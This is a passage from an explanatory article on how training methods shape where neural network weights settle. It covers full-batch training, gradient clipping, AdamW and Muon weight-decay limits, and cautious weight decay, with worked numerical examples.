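The penalty came from the modified loss for shuffled minibatches and was calculated on fixed groups of 32 pictures. Longer training and clipping had already closed about nine-tenths of the gap and brought the training loss close to SGD's. Most of SGD's advantage in this comparison therefore came from fitting the training pictures better. The remaining gap, an error rate of about 6% against SGD's 4% at similar training loss, was a difference in the learned function, and adding the penalty to the loss was enough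 to remove it. Adding this kind of penalty to SGD made almost no difference, which makes sense if SGD already has a similar bias.

These runs still altered the pictures at random during training. When Geiping and colleagues instead used ten fixed versions of every picture, full-batch training reached 95.11% accuracy, against 95.20% for SGD. So gradient noise isn't necessary for good results on this task. The experiment doesn't prove that SGD works through the penalty, because the penalty also lowers the sharpness at which training becomes unstable.

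These results may be more relevant to language models after pretraining. Fine-tuning often repeats a small dataset, as when Marek and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion weights on maths problems for five passes. Reinforcement learning differs from both pretraining and fine-tuning because the model generates its own data and group-relative rewards add further biases.

### Gradient clipping

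Clipping, which helped full-batch training so much, is also common in language-model training. If the gradient is longer than a chosen limit, the program scales it down to that limit. With full batches, this shortens the step without changing its direction, and the clipped gradient is zero only where the true gradient is zero. Clipping therefore changes the path training takes but not the points where it can come to rest.

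With minibatches, clipping can also change where training settles. Suppose again that "The cat sat on the" continues with "mat" three times out of four and with "sofa" once, and that a single weight sets the probability p of "mat", with slope p − y. The average slope is zero at p = 0.75. If the program uses one example per step and limits every slope to a size of 0.5, clipping weakens the correction from "sofa", and the weight drifts until p is about 0.83, where three corrections of 1/6 from "mat" balance one of 1/2 from "sofa". In a large minibatch, the slopes from the two words mostly cancel before clipping, so the shift is much smaller.

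### AdamW's limit on each weight

With plain SGD, weight decay is just another way to write an explicit penalty. The update w ← w − η(∇L + λw), where λ is the strength of the decay, is gradient descent on L + (λ/2)|w|². AdamW instead applies the decay separately from Adam's rescaling:

w ← w − η(m/√v + λw)

Here m is the running average of a weight's slope, and v is the running average of the slope's square. If the slope stays constant, m/√v is +1 or −1, however steep the slope is. Each step then pushes the weight by η, while the decay pulls it back toward zero by ηλ|w|. The pull is stronger than the push once |w| exceeds 1/λ, so the weight can't stay beyond that limit.

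Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, prove what this means for the resting point. If full-batch AdamW converges, and β₁ is no greater than β₂, then every weight ends within the limit 1/λ, and

−λ Σ_i w_i g_i = Σ_i |g_i|

where g_i is the slope of the stated loss for weight i. No term on the left can exceed the matching term on the right, so the two must be equal for each weight separately. Each weight therefore has a slope of zero, or else it is at its limit and the loss would fall only if it went further. These are the standard conditions for a resting point of L when no weight may exceed 1/λ in size.

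For the loss (w − 3)², the two kinds of decay lead to different resting points:

| Decay strength λ | SGD with weight decay | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.86 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 2 |

At λ = 0.5, AdamW's limit is 2. The loss still slopes down towards 3 there, but the push of +1 and the pull of −1 cancel. At λ = 0.1 the limit is 10, which is out of the way, so the weight reaches the minimum of the stated loss. (Tiny oscillations around 3 supply the push that balances the decay.)

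Xie and Li tested the predicted limit on weight size in a two-layer language model, using decay strengths of 1 and 2. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, the largest weight ended within the respective limits of 1 and 0.5; without decay, it kept growing. With β₂ = 0.999, weights stayed above the limits. The theory requires the decay strength λ times the learning rate η to be much smaller than 1 − β₂. This condition is easy to satisfy with λ = 0.1, β₂ = 0.95 and the learning rates typical of language models.

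The limit itself probably matters little in such training. A decay strength of 0.1, as in the AdamW run with 1.3 billion weights, puts the limit at 10, far above the size of most weights. Xie and Li also point out that the weights are unlikely to reach it when the gradient noise is large, because Adam then divides by a number that includes the noise, which makes the average push much smaller than 1.

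A weaker push can change where a weight settles even when the limit is far away. One example is the loss (w − 3)² with λ = 0.1, a small learning rate, β₂ close to 1 and gradient noise with a variance of 15. At w = 2.5, the average slope is −1 and its mean square is 1 + 15 = 16, so the average push is 1/√16 = 1/4. The decay pulls back by 0.1 × 2.5 = 1/4, so the weight settles around 2.5 instead of 3. With minibatches four times as large, it would settle around 2.73. When noise dominates, AdamW's decay acts more like SGD's penalty on squared weights, with a strength that depends on the noise.

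Minibatch noise can change the resting point this way even in single-pass training. Vyas and colleagues could not have detected this effect in their language-model runs, because they used Adam without weight decay.

### Muon's limit on each matrix

Most of a language model's weights are in matrices, tables of numbers that turn one list of values into another. Apart from rotations, a matrix stretches its input by different factors in different perpendicular directions. These factors are its singular values, and the largest is the spectral norm. The optimizer Muon averages a matrix's recent gradients, then sets all the singular values of that average to about 1. Its update is therefore about the same size in every direction, much as Adam changes every weight by about the same amount when gradients are steady.

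Weight decay again pulls back in proportion to size, so the limit 1/λ now applies to the spectral norm. Chen, Li and Liu (2025), in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, give the condition at a resting point. If W is the weight matrix and G is the gradient of the stated loss, then W is within the limit and

−λ⟨W, G⟩ = the sum of the singular values of G

where ⟨W, G⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds the products. In every direction where the loss still has a slope, the matrix is already stretching by the maximum amount.

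Suppose the loss for a two-by-two matrix is half the sum of squared differences from a target that stretches one direction by 3 and the other by 1. With λ = 0.5, Muon settles at a matrix that stretches these directions by 2 and 1. The gradient there has singular values of 1 and 0, and −λ⟨W, G⟩ is 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 1, as the condition requires.

At the same decay strength, AdamW and Muon allow different matrices. With λ = 0.5, AdamW permits a two-by-two matrix whose four entries are all 2. That matrix stretches the input (1, 1) to (4, 4), a factor of 4, which is twice Muon's limit. Dang and colleagues say it is standard practice to use Muon for most matrices and AdamW for the remaining parameters, including the model's input and output tables, so a single run can have both kinds of limit.

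Chen and colleagues prove that the limit holds even with noisy minibatches, because each push has a bounded size. Their proof of the full resting condition requires the learning rate to shrink and the noise to vanish. In tests on image classifiers and on language models with 100 million and 300 million weights, the singular values stayed within the limit. Those tests used decay strengths of 2 and 4, which are 20 and 40 times the 0.1 used in the AdamW run above, so they confirm the limit when it is tight but don't show how much the limit changes the outputs of a model trained with weaker decay.

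### Weight decay that leaves the resting points alone

If decay helps language models by moving the resting point, the benefit should disappear when decay no longer moves it. *Cautious Weight Decay* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests a version that applies decay only to weights the optimiser is already pushing towards zero. In the example where the minimum is at 3, a weight at 2 gets no decay because Adam is pushing it up, so it continues to 3 however strong the decay is.

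Where many settings have zero slope, this decay still affects which one the weights reach. On the earlier line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, it can move the weights from (−1, 3) to (0, 2.5), bringing both closer to zero. It stops there because shrinking w₂ further would make w₁ grow.

With AdamW, Muon and Lion, cautious weight decay generally gave a lower final loss than standard decay in language models with 338 million to 2 billion weights. The benefit of decay therefore doesn't depend on moving the point where the weights would settle away from that of the stated loss. It probably comes from decay's effect on the path the weights take, since such runs stop well before the weights settle. At λ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.0006, standard decay alone would take about 11,500 steps to halve a weight.
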